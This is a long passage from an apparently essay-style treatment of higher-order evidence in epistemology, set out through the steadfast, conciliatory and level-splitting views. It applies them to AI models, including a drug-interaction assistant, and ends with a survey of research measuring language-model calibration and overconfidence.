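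He argues that she must give even the first colleague's verdict some weight. If she could ignore it, she would enter the second colleague's office just as confident as before and could ignore that verdict too, and so on through the whole profession. She should take her colleagues' verdicts into account because she can judge the quality of her own reasoning, but not perfectly.

On Kelly's total evidence view, what one should believe depends on both the original evidence and the higher-order evidence. Kelly says a genuine proof is extremely strong evidence, and one person's failure to appreciate it does not easily outweigh it. But he gives no formula for weighing the two kinds of evidence and doubts that either kind counts for more in general. As more peers weigh in independently, their opinions can eventually swamp the original evidence.

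Adding to the model's record of 400 past proofs would make the 60% figure more precise, but it wouldn't count against the new proof as rejections by more colleagues would. In a case closer to the model's, Kelly says he would trust a calculation less if he had done it late at night, when he knows he is prone to mistakes, even if he had reasoned exactly as he would have in the morning. So his later view presumably implies that the model should lose some confidence, though its confidence perhaps shouldn't fall all the way to 60%.

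### Mistakes about rationality

Other philosophers deny that a sound reasoner could have such a reason for doubt. Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, defends the thesis that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." Most false beliefs need not be irrational. If a misprinted reference book leads the drug assistant to give the wrong dose, the assistant may still have reasoned perfectly well. But the thesis implies that if the assistant believes a single anecdote justifies certainty about a dose, it has made a rational mistake, even if eminent pharmacists told it that one anecdote was enough.

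Titelbaum's argument starts from the claim that epistemic akrasia, holding a belief while also believing that reason forbids it, is irrational. *Higher-Order Evidence in Science* (Justin, 2024) identifies a second premise, that the requirements of rationality apply to everyone in every situation. Suppose reason requires the model to believe its theorem, and a warning could make it rational to believe that reason forbids this. By the second premise, the model is still required to believe the theorem after the warning. It could then rationally hold both beliefs, which the first premise rules out. So the warning can't make it rational to believe that reason forbids believing the theorem.

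But one can also use the ban on akrasia to argue in the other direction. Whiting explains that some philosophers think the warning makes the second belief rational, and so makes it irrational to keep believing the theorem. The ban only rules out both beliefs being rational together. To favour the theorem, Titelbaum adds that everyone has a priori justification, available by reflection alone, for true beliefs about what their situation requires, and that no empirical evidence can defeat this justification. Whiting doubts that fallible people always have such justification, or that it always outweighs the evidence against it. Claire Field's *It's OK to Make Mistakes* also argues that denying that mistakes about rationality can be rational doesn't solve the puzzle.

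Smithies makes a narrower claim, that evidence can mislead us about how we responded to it but never about what it supports. Where P is how probable the evidence makes something,

if P(p) = n, then P(P(p) = n) = 1.

In other words, evidence that makes p 90% probable also makes it certain that p is 90% probable. This rules out cases like Chloe's unmarked clock, in which someone is rationally unsure how confident she should be.

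Smithies illustrates the distinction with a mother who believes her son is innocent of a crime. She knows good evidence supports this, but she suspects she believes it out of wishful thinking. She can coherently think that she believes the right thing for the wrong reasons. Likewise, an ideal reasoner in the model's place could conclude that the theorem is true, that its evidence supports the theorem, and that it probably reached that conclusion by luck. Smithies thinks a non-ideal reasoner who drew the same conclusion would only add a second dogmatic belief to the first.

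### A proof and a dosage

A second model correctly recalls that the maximum daily dose of a certain drug is 4 grams, but it has no reference text to check. Its record is as poor as the first model's. Should it also stay confident in its answer?

The entailment argument gives the second model no reason to stay 90% confident. Unlike the first model, which has premises that entail its theorem, the second has only a figure it produced when asked, and nothing it has now entails that the figure is right. How strongly the figure supports the answer depends on how often such figures are correct. If they are correct 60% of the time, the evidence never supported 90% confidence, and a steadfast theorist can agree that the model should lower it. The poor record undercuts the model's evidence in the same way that learning a wall is lit by a red light undercuts the evidence that the wall is red.

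Even if the model's evidence includes a pharmacology text from its training that clearly gave the dose, the model can't reread it. If it stood firm because of that text, it would stand just as firm on a dose it had made up and mistaken for a memory.

The drug assistant falls between the two models. Its evidence includes the relevant passage as well as its own output, but a statement that two drugs "may interact in some patients" supports an answer without entailing it. Further premises can weaken such support. Christensen and Lasonen-Aarnio nevertheless argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that such evidence keeps its force after a warning. The steadfast view therefore has a distinctive implication for the assistant too, though it can't rely on logic alone.

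A conciliationist can also treat the proof and the dosage differently. If the model's short proofs are sound 98% of the time and most of its errors are in long ones, the 98% is more relevant to a short proof than the model's overall record. The intuition that a model can stay confident in a short proof despite a poor overall record may come as much from this difference in reliability as from the steadfast view.

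Now suppose the first model writes its proof in a formal language, and an external program that checks every step accepts it. Suppose also that the program accepts all sound proofs and 1% of faulty ones. Starting from the 60% in the record, the probability that the proof is sound becomes

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.01) ≈ 0.993.

The result makes the warning matter much less here, because confidence in the proof no longer depends mainly on the model's judgment. The warning still stands: 160 of the earlier proofs were faulty, and one success hardly changes that rate. The program's result is also new first-order evidence, since a mathematician who had never seen the proof could learn from it that the theorem is true. A conciliationist can accept this evidence without hesitation, because the program didn't use the reasoning that the warning puts in doubt.

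The model's judgment still matters in one step, translating the user's question into the formal statement that the program checks. If a tenth of the model's faulty answers pass because it proved something other than what the user asked, the figure is only about 94%.

The entailment argument has trouble explaining why the check is useful. If the model's evidence entails the theorem, the theorem is already as probable as it can be, and the program can't make it more probable. Yet a rise from 60% to 99% seems like a real improvement. Smithies could say that the check gives the model a better basis for its belief without strengthening the evidence. But then what the evidence entails can't settle how confident the model should be.

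### The charge of dogmatism

Suppose the model had instead claimed that odd squares always leave a remainder of 1 on division by 16. It argues as before, but says that one of k and k + 1 is always divisible by 4. This is false when k = 1, since neither 1 nor 2 is divisible by 4, and the claim fails for 3² = 9, which leaves a remainder of 9. If the model misses the error, it will be as confident in this proof as in the first. Following the rule "stand firm if your proof is sound" will lead it to stand firm both times.

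Kelly admits that good and bad reasoning can feel exactly alike, but he denies that this makes them equally justified. That seems right about the two proofs, and a mathematician could explain why the first deserves belief and the second doesn't. But the model can't use his view to decide when to stay confident, because it would already need to know which of its proofs were sound.

Justin argues that the steadfast view would also make ordinary scientific practices, such as assessing the evidence in systematic reviews, irrational. He imagines Max, a doctoral student who tests a new antibiotic late in the evening after a ten-hour shift. She later reads that researchers in such conditions spoil half their experiments. On the steadfast view, he says, she should ignore this.

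A steadfast theorist has a good answer to the charge of dogmatism in Max's case. If Max may have put the wrong compound in some of the dishes, the dishes are weaker evidence about the antibiotic, no matter who interprets them. The charge is more serious when only the reasoning is in doubt, as with the two proofs.

Smithies accepts that the charge of dogmatism applies to human beings. He argues that a belief is justified only if it comes from a general disposition to believe what the evidence supports. If the pilot in his example would ignore a warning about hypoxia, he would also ignore a co-pilot who pointed out a real mistake in his arithmetic. His belief about the fuel is therefore dogmatic, even though it is correct. Smithies concludes that such a pilot lacked knowledge about the fuel even before the warning, so the warning doesn't take it away.

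Oddly, this means that whether a model knows a theorem can depend on how it would respond to a warning it never receives. But it is still sensible to ask whether a model would hold on to a faulty proof as well as a sound one, and developers can test this by giving the same warning after both kinds of proof.

### Norms for imperfect reasoners

An ideal reasoner could stand firm without being dogmatic in this way, because it would keep its sound proofs and give up its faulty ones. According to Smithies, ideal standards therefore favour standing firm, while non-ideal standards require the rest of us to give up both the belief and the opinion that our evidence supports it. He compares ordinary reasoners to Professor Procrastinate, who should decline an invitation to review a book because he would probably never finish the review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Smithies's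 2019 book instead recommended epistemic akrasia for ordinary reasoners.

Schoenfield draws a similar distinction between plans to follow and plans to make, but she judges plans by accuracy. Smithies asks why the risk of a false belief should outweigh the chance of a true one, and sees no compelling answer. The Brier score offers an answer, because it penalises confident errors so heavily that a pilot who is right only half the time scores worse with 99% confidence than with 50%.

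Joshua DiPaolo also proposes separate norms for ideal and non-ideal reasoners, drawing on work in political philosophy about what to do when the ideal is out of reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his ideal norms set a standard of perfection for everyone, while his non-ideal norms tell imperfect reasoners how to approach it. On this view, ideal rationality requires ignoring higher-order evidence, while non-ideal rationality requires respecting it.

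Joshua Schechter suggests that our limited ability to check ourselves may instead excuse us from further checking once we have done what we can. This would be a good reason for a model not to keep rechecking its proof indefinitely, but not for it to ignore its track record, because lowering its confidence from 90% to 60% takes almost no effort.

We know the model in the example is not ideal, because 160 of its proofs were faulty. DiPaolo and Smithies would therefore both have it take the record seriously. In practice, this is also what a conciliationist wants, though her reasons differ from theirs. She may think the theorem is no longer well supported for the model, whereas Smithies thinks the support is intact but the model can't be trusted to use it. If he is right, losing confidence in a sound proof makes the model worse off in one respect, and it would be better to make it good enough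 at spotting faulty proofs that it no longer had to doubt sound ones.

Conciliation also has a problem that steadfastness avoids. Since many able philosophers reject conciliatory principles, a conciliationist seems bound to become less confident in them. If she then stops following them, she loses her reason for doubting them, returns to them, and has to doubt them again. Kelly avoided this loop in 2006 because he didn't treat disagreement with his steadfast view as a reason to doubt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga replies that conciliatory principles must not apply to themselves, because our most basic methods of forming beliefs have to support their own use. Christensen replies that a conciliationist should keep following her principle even while she reasonably doubts it, since it doesn't require her to follow whichever principle she currently thinks is most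 rational. This breaks the loop, but she will then hold some beliefs she suspects are irrational, so Christensen has to accept that such epistemic akrasia is sometimes rational.

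## The level-splitting view: keep the answer, doubt that it was well supported

Level-splitters accept epistemic akrasia much more readily than Christensen does. On their view, Aisha should use her gauges only to judge how much fuel she has, and her altitude only to judge how well she is thinking. She should stay highly confident that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support that conclusion.

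The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several ways philosophers have reached this view. Allen Coates suggests judging a belief separately from the rule used to form it, since a bad rule sometimes has good results. Brian Weatherson argues against a relative of the Calibration Rule that he calls "Judgments Screen Evidence". Under this principle, evidence no longer counts separately once someone has based a judgment on it. If he is right, Aisha's gauges still count after she has begun to doubt herself. Timothy Williamson starts from the limits of eyesight, using the example of the unmarked clock.

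The level-splitting view is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to ignore evidence. Under Independence, Anton the anaesthetist had to set aside his notes about the patient, and if he were steadfast, he would dismiss the warning about the mushrooms. On the level-splitting view, he uses the notes to choose the dose and the warning to judge how well he chose it.

The level-splitting view works only if evidence can mislead people about what that evidence supports. Smithies and Titelbaum deny that it can. Field (2020), in *Anti-Exceptionalism About Requirements of Epistemic Rationality*, argues that someone's total evidence can support false beliefs about what rationality requires, just as it can support false beliefs about other things.

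### What the assistant should think

Suppose the drug assistant read the reference texts on the new pair correctly, and they do support 90% confidence that the drugs interact. A level-splitter would say that the assistant should stay at 90% and use its record only to judge whether the texts warrant that much confidence.

All 160 of the assistant's past errors came from poor judgment, so it judged the texts well in at most 240 of 400 cases, or 60%. The proportion is smaller if some of its right answers were lucky. If a misreading still leads to the right answer half the time, 320 misreadings would account for the 160 errors and 160 of the right answers, leaving only 80 cases, or 20%, in which the assistant judged well. On these figures, it should be 90% confident that the two drugs interact but only 20% confident that 90% was warranted.

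As on the steadfast view, this advice is only for an assistant that read the texts correctly.

The low figure must be the assistant's confidence that its answer was well supported, not that it is correct. The assistant knows that its answer is "they interact", so the answer is correct if and only if the drugs interact. If it gave 90% to an interaction and 60% to its answer being correct, it would be inconsistent, because it would be giving two probabilities to the same thing. No level-splitter recommends that.

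Level-splitting also differs from the proposal that a model should lower only its stated confidence, which concerns what the model says rather than what it believes. An assistant that is 90% sure the drugs interact, thinks the texts fully support this, and tells the pharmacist "60%" does not have split beliefs. Its beliefs are the steadfast ones, and it is being careful about what it says. An assistant with split beliefs, which Agolli defends in some circumstances, could say 90%, 60%, or nothing.

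### Can a warning defeat a belief?

Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) gives the most detailed argument for the view in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*. She begins with the common idea that a belief is justified if it results from following correct rules. A rule pairs circumstances with the beliefs one should or may have in them. One correct rule for the assistant might be to believe whatever its reference texts support, to the degree that they support it.

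The assistant follows this rule, becomes 90% confident, and then sees its record. The texts have not changed, so the rule still requires 90%. If the record makes it irrational to stay at 90%, another correct rule must require lower confidence. But the assistant cannot follow both rules at once. Anyone who thinks higher-order evidence defeats beliefs has to explain how both rules can be correct, or why one of them isn't.

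One could amend the first rule so that the assistant follows the texts unless it has evidence that it misread them. But the assistant might then receive evidence that it is bad at applying the amended rule, perhaps because it often misjudges which records are relevant to the rule. The amended rule would then need another exception, and so on. Lasonen-Aarnio's example is a rule for perception, to believe what seems to be the case unless there is reason to think that appearances are a poor guide. She imagines that it looks to her as if it is snowing, and that she has misleading evidence that she took a drug that makes people misjudge how things look to them. This isn't evidence that appearances are a poor guide to the weather, so under the rule she should still believe that it is snowing.

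Another option is to rank the rules, so that a rule about warnings overrides a rule about texts. But the assistant could get evidence that the ranking is wrong, or that it tends to misapply the ranking. If such evidence can defeat the ranking, there must be a ranking of rankings, then a ranking of those, and so on. If it can't, there is at least one rule that no warning can defeat. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks Christensen faces the same choice, because he needs to rank the requirements to say that lowering confidence is the best way out of the pilot's dilemma.

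The remaining option is a single rule that gives the right response for every possible situation, so that there is no second rule for it to conflict with. Philosophers call this an Über-rule. Lasonen-Aarnio imagines finding the entry for her present situation in a chart of this rule, when an oracle she has reason to trust tells her that the entry is wrong. A defender could leave the chart blank for such cases. But Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that anyone could state the rest of the rule in a finite, informative way, or be guided by it, and many philosophers wanted epistemic rules to provide guidance.

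She admits that this argument is not conclusive. She concludes that we should stop assuming that evidence of a flaw in one's reasoning always makes it irrational to keep the belief. She argues that it can be rational to believe a rule is flawed even when it is not rational to stop following it.

Bradley (2019), in *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?*, replies by accepting much of what she counts as a drawback. He argues that every simple epistemic rule is open to defeat, and that no simple rules connect the facts of someone's situation with what they should believe. He thinks this is easier to accept about belief than about ethics. His view leaves an unwieldy, possibly infinitely long Über-rule that applies to everyone, and even that is open to defeat.

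Bradley's rule would be useless as an instruction, but it could still be a correct account of what is rational. A complete account of the best move in every chess position would also be correct but far too long to use, and players manage with rough principles. Level-splitters also can't easily object that the rule fails to guide, because an assistant that misreads most of its texts can't reliably follow their advice either.

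Lasonen-Aarnio's argument also leaves room for some defeat. She argues against the idea that higher-order evidence can defeat any belief. Conee points out in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that some theories of higher-order defeat escape her main argument. The regress of exceptions continues only as long as new doubts arrive. The assistant has a record of misreading drug texts, but no record of being unable to lower its confidence from 90% to 60%. She could ask why the rule for making this correction should be safe from doubt when the rule about texts isn't. The obvious answer is that, as far as anyone knows, the assistant applies the correction rule well and the rule about texts badly.

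### Luck and akrasia

Even if no rule forbids split beliefs, they have strange consequences. Staffel's *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* retells a case from Sophie Horowitz in which a police detective named Sam correctly works out from the evidence that Lucy stole some jewels. A colleague then reminds him that he has hardly slept, and that lack of sleep has often led him into errors. If Sam splits levels, he will remain confident that Lucy is the thief while thinking that his evidence probably doesn't point to her.

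Turnbull and Sampson, in *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement*, set out two objections that Horowitz makes to beliefs like Sam's. First, people usually arrive at true beliefs by judging their evidence correctly, so Sam will have to conclude that he identified the thief by luck. Second, he can reason that because Lucy did it and his evidence suggests she didn't, his evidence is misleading. Horowitz grants that it is sometimes rational to think one's evidence is misleading. But Sam can identify the specific belief that he thinks his evidence fails to support, and she thinks he should revise it.

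Turnbull and Sampson defend a restricted kind of level-splitting that avoids both objections. In their example, Peyton believes that eating animals is wrong. Her friend Brenna, whose moral judgment she respects, believes that it is permissible, partly because their culture accepts it. Peyton doesn't think cultural acceptance is relevant, so she can believe that eating animals is wrong while admitting that the considerations Brenna counts as relevant do not support that belief.

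Peyton can sensibly believe this without relying on luck, because she still thinks the considerations that really matter are on her side. That reasoning doesn't help Sam or the assistant, because Sam's sleeplessness casts doubt on how he read his evidence, and the assistant's record casts doubt on how it read its own.

### Marking one's own answers

Horowitz also objects that level-splitting permits bootstrapping, which means using a doubtful method's own results as evidence that the method is reliable. If Aisha may trust her conclusion about the fuel despite the warning, she may do the same on many flights. She could then look back, count all her conclusions as correct, and decide that she was never impaired.

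Suppose the assistant answers 20 new questions at 90% confidence. By luck, it reads all the texts correctly, so a level-splitter would have it keep all 20 answers. It has no answer key, so it marks its answers by comparing each one with what it believes about the drugs, and gives itself 20 out of 20.

A score of 20 out of 20 on an independent check would be strong evidence of reliability. An assistant that was right 60% of the time would get that score about once in 27,000 attempts, while one that was right 90% of the time would be more than 3,000 times likelier to get it, since (0.9/0.6)²⁰ is about 3,325. If the assistant began 99% sure that its reliability was 60%, and the only alternative was 90%, the score would make it about 97% sure of the alternative, and it could then dismiss the warning. But the assistant would have scored 20 out of 20 by this method however bad its answers were,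 so the score is no evidence of its reliability.

A level-splitter can say this and forbid the assistant to count the score. The difficulty remains, because it doesn't depend on the marking. An assistant that is 90% confident in each of 20 answers should expect 18 to be right, but based on its record it should expect 12. Both kinds of evidence bear on the single question of how many answers are right, so the advice to use each kind for its own question doesn't help.

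If the assistant expects 12 right answers, it can't be 90% confident in all 20. If it expects 18, it has to believe in a great deal of luck, though the luck seemed modest with one answer. It thinks it judges the texts well only 20% of the time, or in 4 of the 20 cases, so it has to expect 14 of the 16 misreadings to have led to right answers anyway. If misreadings lead to the right answer half the time, and independently of one another, the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 480.

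A level-splitter could insist that the texts do support all 20 answers, so the assistant should expect 18 of them to be correct. But if the assistant may use the texts to conclude that it is doing much better than its record, it may also use them to doubt that it misread them. That would bring level-splitting close to the steadfast view.

### When a mismatch is harmless

The unmarked clock example suggests that epistemic akrasia isn't always irrational, and if it were, these objections would hardly be needed. Chloe is rightly 50% confident that the hand is at 20, but she knows 50% is too high if the hand is at 19 or 21. So she thinks her confidence may well be too high and can't be too low, yet she shouldn't lower it.

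Her situation is less strange than it sounds. She is 50% sure that 50% is warranted only because she is 50% sure that the hand is at 20. This is one doubt described in two ways, and she has already allowed for it. Elga's repaired principle, New Rational Reflection, gives the right result here:

Cr(A | Pr is ideal) = Pr(A | Pr is ideal),

where Cr is a person's confidence and Pr is a candidate for the ideally rational one. If Chloe supposes that the ideal confidence levels are her own, she can work out that the hand must be at 20. An ideal thinker who made the same supposition would be equally certain of it. Both sides of the equation are therefore 1, and she can stay at 50%.

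Philosophers disagree about how far this case generalises. Horowitz allows akrasia when someone can expect the evidence to point away from the truth. Weatherson thinks this condition is too narrow, as do Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio in joint work. Robert Stalnaker, like Smithies, rejects the case itself.

Even if the case is possible, the assistant's mismatch is of another kind. Its doubt about the texts comes from 400 old answers and not from any doubt about the two drugs, so its 90% doesn't already allow for it. We can see the difference by asking what each of them should think on the supposition that the original confidence was unwarranted. Chloe should then be certain that the hand isn't at 20. The assistant should think that it misread the texts, and its misreadings lead to the right answer half the time. If we give the 20% chance of a sound reading full marks for accuracy, as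 the example assumes, its confidence in the interaction comes to

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

This is the conciliatory answer. To avoid it, a level-splitter has to say that the texts support the interaction just as strongly even supposing the assistant misread them. That may be true, but the assistant can only judge what the texts support by relying on a reading that it thinks is probably wrong.

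### A justified belief and a bad disposition

Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that something is wrong with people who ignore warnings, but denies that the fault lies in their belief. Someone who keeps a conclusion after a warning may be responding correctly to the evidence and still show a disposition that will often lead to error. She calls this being unreasonable, which she distinguishes from being irrational or unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the distinction in ethics between how good a rule is and how good the result of following it is on a particular occasion, since the two don't always match.

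The assistant might therefore be justified in staying at 90% here, although an assistant that does so would also stay at 90% when it had misread the texts. This explains why Aisha's stubbornness seems wrong even if her gauges still support her conclusion.

Smithies objects that, on Lasonen-Aarnio's account, the stubborn pilot still knows that he has enough fuel and is merely unreasonable. The pilot could even go on to infer that his impaired brain happened to get this one right, which Smithies finds hard to believe. Smithies also argues that knowledge depends on more general abilities. Someone who believes Fermat's Last Theorem out of wishful thinking couldn't be wrong about it, because it is a necessary truth, but she doesn't know it. Finally, it is normally permissible to act on what you know, yet the pilot's family could justly be angry with him for flying on. Lasonen-Aarnio answers that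 we tend to confuse knowledge with reasonable belief, but Smithies regards this kind of explanation as a last resort.

His example of the theorem is the most persuasive of these objections, but it applies best to beliefs with no good basis at all, and the stubborn pilot did work out his fuel correctly. The point on which Lasonen-Aarnio and Smithies agree matters more for the assistant. Its developers can't approve its beliefs one at a time. They can only choose how to train it to respond to warnings, which means choosing a disposition. By Lasonen-Aarnio's own standard for dispositions, they should prefer an assistant that lowers its confidence when warned, unless they can build one that holds firm only when it has read the texts correctly.

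Alex Worsnip also divides the verdict in two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes the requirement to respond to one's evidence from the requirement to be coherent. If the assistant stays at 90% while doubting that the texts support that confidence, it believes what its evidence supports but is incoherent. If it lowers its confidence to match its doubts, it becomes coherent but departs from its evidence. For Christensen, such a conflict arises within rationality itself, whereas Worsnip thinks the two requirements are of different kinds.

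Worsnip's distinction explains why something seems wrong whatever the assistant does, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should do. Coherence alone doesn't settle this either, because the assistant could become coherent by lowering its confidence to 60% or by dismissing its record and deciding that 90% was warranted after all. Smithies rejects the distinction because he thinks anyone who responds correctly to the evidence will also be coherent.

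### A provisional answer

A last difficulty is that someone can have good evidence for a belief without properly basing the belief on that evidence. Paul Silva argues that a warning takes away only the proper basing. Sam's evidence still points to Lucy, but he can no longer properly base a belief on it. Since his evidence doesn't support any other belief about the thief, it seems that he can't justifiably believe anything about who the thief is.

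Staffel avoids the problem by distinguishing two roles that a degree of confidence can have. It can be terminal, the conclusion of one's reasoning, or transitional, a placeholder while the reasoning continues. In her example, a detective named Fletcher investigates a murder that Manny committed and tried to pin on Fred. At first glance, she is 90% confident that Fred did it. As she goes over the same evidence more carefully, she notices things that don't fit, and her confidence falls to 2%.

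Fletcher's 90% was reasonable at that stage. It would have been less reasonable to start at 2% by assuming the opposite of whatever the evidence seemed to show, even though she ended up at 2%. She also wasn't akratic, though she knew the evidence might not support her 90%. She never treated it as her settled opinion, and she would not have accused Fred based on it.

On Staffel's view, a warning turns a conclusion back into a provisional opinion. How far one's confidence should fall depends on which steps are in doubt. If Sam had narrowed the suspects to two while he was still fresh, and his tired reasoning was no better than guessing, he should give each suspect 50% until he has slept. He shouldn't arrest Lucy in the meantime, though he could say he suspects her and needs to check. If two friends calculate their shares of a lunch bill and one gets $25 while the other gets $27, each can give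 both answers 50% for now. Neither can treat that as a final opinion, because they know the sum has only one right answer and that they can redo it.

On this account, therefore, level-splitters are right that the warning leaves the original evidence as strong as it was, conciliationists are right that confidence should fall, and nobody has to be akratic. The drawback, which Staffel acknowledges, is that we need separate standards for provisional opinions and conclusions. She thinks a single standard couldn't explain why Fletcher's early confidence was rational but no basis for an accusation.

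The proposal suits the assistant well if it can reopen the question. It could hold 60% provisionally, consult a second database, and return to 90% if its reading of the texts holds up. But unlike Sam's judgment, the assistant's won't recover with sleep. Staffel says there is no point in reasoning again unless one can improve on the first attempt. If the assistant can only reread the same texts in the same way, the same warning will apply to every new conclusion. She allows people to act on provisional opinions when they have no time to finish or the task is too hard for them, so an assistant with no independent check would have to go on using 60%.

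## Which of a model's confidences is miscalibrated

The drug assistant was right about 60% of the time when it gave 90% confidence. So far we have supposed that its answer probability, its self-assessment and the number on the pharmacist's screen were all 90%, but in real models they often differ. If the answer probabilities for those 400 answers were about 60%, and only the number on the screen was 90%, the developers should correct only that number. Even a conciliationist wouldn't want the assistant's first-order confidence to fall, because it already matches the record. But if the answer probabilities were 90% too, correcting only the number on the screen would leave the assistant planning dosing schedules as if it were rarely wrong. The three philosophical views disagree only about this second case, so it matters which case real models are in.

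### Measuring each kind of confidence

Researchers usually summarise miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. The assistant gave all its answers at 90% confidence and got 60% right, so its error is 0.30.

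Even the simplest measure of first-order confidence, the probability of the letter a model chooses on a multiple-choice question, can be defined in two ways. Suppose a model gives 8% to "A", 2% to "B" and 90% to "The", because it tends to begin with a full sentence. Its confidence in A is 8% if we take the raw figure and 80% if we count only the letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two definitions for five small models on five tests. The expected calibration error differed by 0.15 on average. In the most extreme case, the same model with the same answers had an error of 0.89 on the raw figure and 0.07 when they counted only the letters.

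In another method, researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) use a version of this method from Kadavath and colleagues (2022) in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They call the result logit confidence, after the raw scores behind a model's probabilities. But it is the model's assessment of its answer, which can differ from the probability of the answer itself.

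When answers are free-form, researchers can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. An assistant that says "they interact" in nine runs out of ten has roughly 90% first-order confidence. The method takes a lot of computation, and agreement shows only that an answer is stable. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash the same 99 trivia questions, then asked each question three more times. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong, and on four of them it repeated the mistake in all three new answers. Sonnet 5 did the same on two of its eight errors.

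Researchers with access to a model's inner workings can also train a classifier, called a probe, on its activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. A probe might predict whether an answer is right or what the model will do next. This can show that the model contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

Stated confidence is the easiest kind to collect, but it depends on how one asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for a confidence rating. The ratings moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4 and 9% of them crossed an 80% cutoff. With one wording of the original question, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence rating for only 0.2% of the items in a sentiment test, compared with at least 94% for three other wordings.

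Finally, researchers can infer confidence from choices, such as whether a model abstains, places a bet or looks something up. This works only if they know or assume what the model stood to gain or lose.

All these measures also depend on a correct answer key, because a right answer marked wrong looks just like overconfidence. When Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand, they corrected seven and dropped one disputed question. This raised measured accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet 5.

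### Two parts of one error

If we know a model's accuracy, its answer probabilities and its stated confidence on the same questions, we can split its overconfidence in two:

stated confidence − accuracy = (stated confidence − answer probability) + (answer probability − accuracy).

The first part is an error in the report, and the second is an error in the first-order confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee collected all three figures on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options each. Stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the answer probability. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives the split for each model, in percentage points (the parts may not add up exactly because of rounding).

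| Model | Accuracy (%) | Total overconfidence | Error in the report | Error in the answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29 | 61 | 47 | 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 71 | 49 | 22 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26 | 67 | 34 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16 | 78 | 25 | 53 |

Llama's answer probabilities were about right on average, with an expected calibration error of only 0.09. If its developers made it report those probabilities, almost all of its overconfidence would disappear. The same change would leave Gemma reporting about 69% confidence in answers that are right 16% of the time. Two models with similarly overconfident stated answers can therefore need different fixes, and nobody could tell which fix each needs from its stated confidence alone.

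These are weak models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and guessing would have scored 10%. On the four easier tests, the difference in calibration between the two kinds of confidence was usually near zero or varied in direction. Llama's overconfidence fell from 60 points to 32 when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, although only one version of the questions gave enough readable ratings to count. The table is better evidence that either kind of confidence can be miscalibrated than of which one is miscalibrated in larger models.

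A larger model, GPT-4o, shows some evidence of first-order error. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had to correct its answer probabilities before using them. They used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score for each option by a fixed number before turning the scores into probabilities. Any number above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The best value for GPT-4o was 4.1, which would turn a 99% to 1% split between two options into roughly 75% to 25%. The raw probabilities were therefore far too extreme, and a model that reported them faithfully would have been overconfident.

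Pal and colleagues' results seem to contradict the table. Across their experiments, the average calibration error was 0.43 for logit confidence and 0.13 for stated confidence, which suggests that adjusting stated confidence to match the model's probabilities would make it less calibrated. But their logit confidence generally came from asking the model whether its answer was correct, so the comparison is mostly between two ways of getting a self-assessment. They also didn't use every method in every experiment, so the averages cover different tasks.

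### Recent models

For the most capable models of 2026, outsiders can usually measure only the total, because they can't see the answer probabilities. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several of these models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol was 98% confident on average and 97% accurate. Three others were underconfident: Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 89% confidence and 97% accuracy, Qwen3.8-Max 90% and 96%, and Grok-4.6 89% and 94%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, averaging 98% confidence and 84% accuracy.

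Sánchez also had models answer questions about a folder of invented financial documents, some of which required linking facts from up to five places. When the folder contained only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 83% of the time and stated 98.5% confidence. Its accuracy was 14 points lower than on the charts, but its stated confidence was about the same, so it did not adjust its confidence for difficulty. Subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would not fix this, because the chart ratings were already accurate. These figures come from one author at one company, who reports that several of his conclusions depend on how he graded the answers.

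Calibration looked better on the trivia questions that Meyer and colleagues used. Stated confidence had a calibration error of about 0.03 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.05 for Sonnet 5, and both models rated right answers higher than wrong ones well over 90% of the time. But when DeepSeek Flash judged the same answers in a separate step, its average confidence was 78%, although 91% were right. So a model can be well calibrated when it states its confidence with an answer and underconfident when it reviews that answer. The models made too few errors for these results to show how either would do on questions it finds hard.

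### What a confidence report tracks

The split treats stated confidence as an attempt to report how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran's results cast doubt on this, because stated confidence predicted a model's later decision to commit or abstain better than it predicted correctness. In models that answer without writing out their reasoning, stated confidence had a discrimination score of 0.51 to 0.68 for correctness, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the answer probability. Across eight models, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher on average for the later decision than for correctness, while the answer probability predicted both about equally well.

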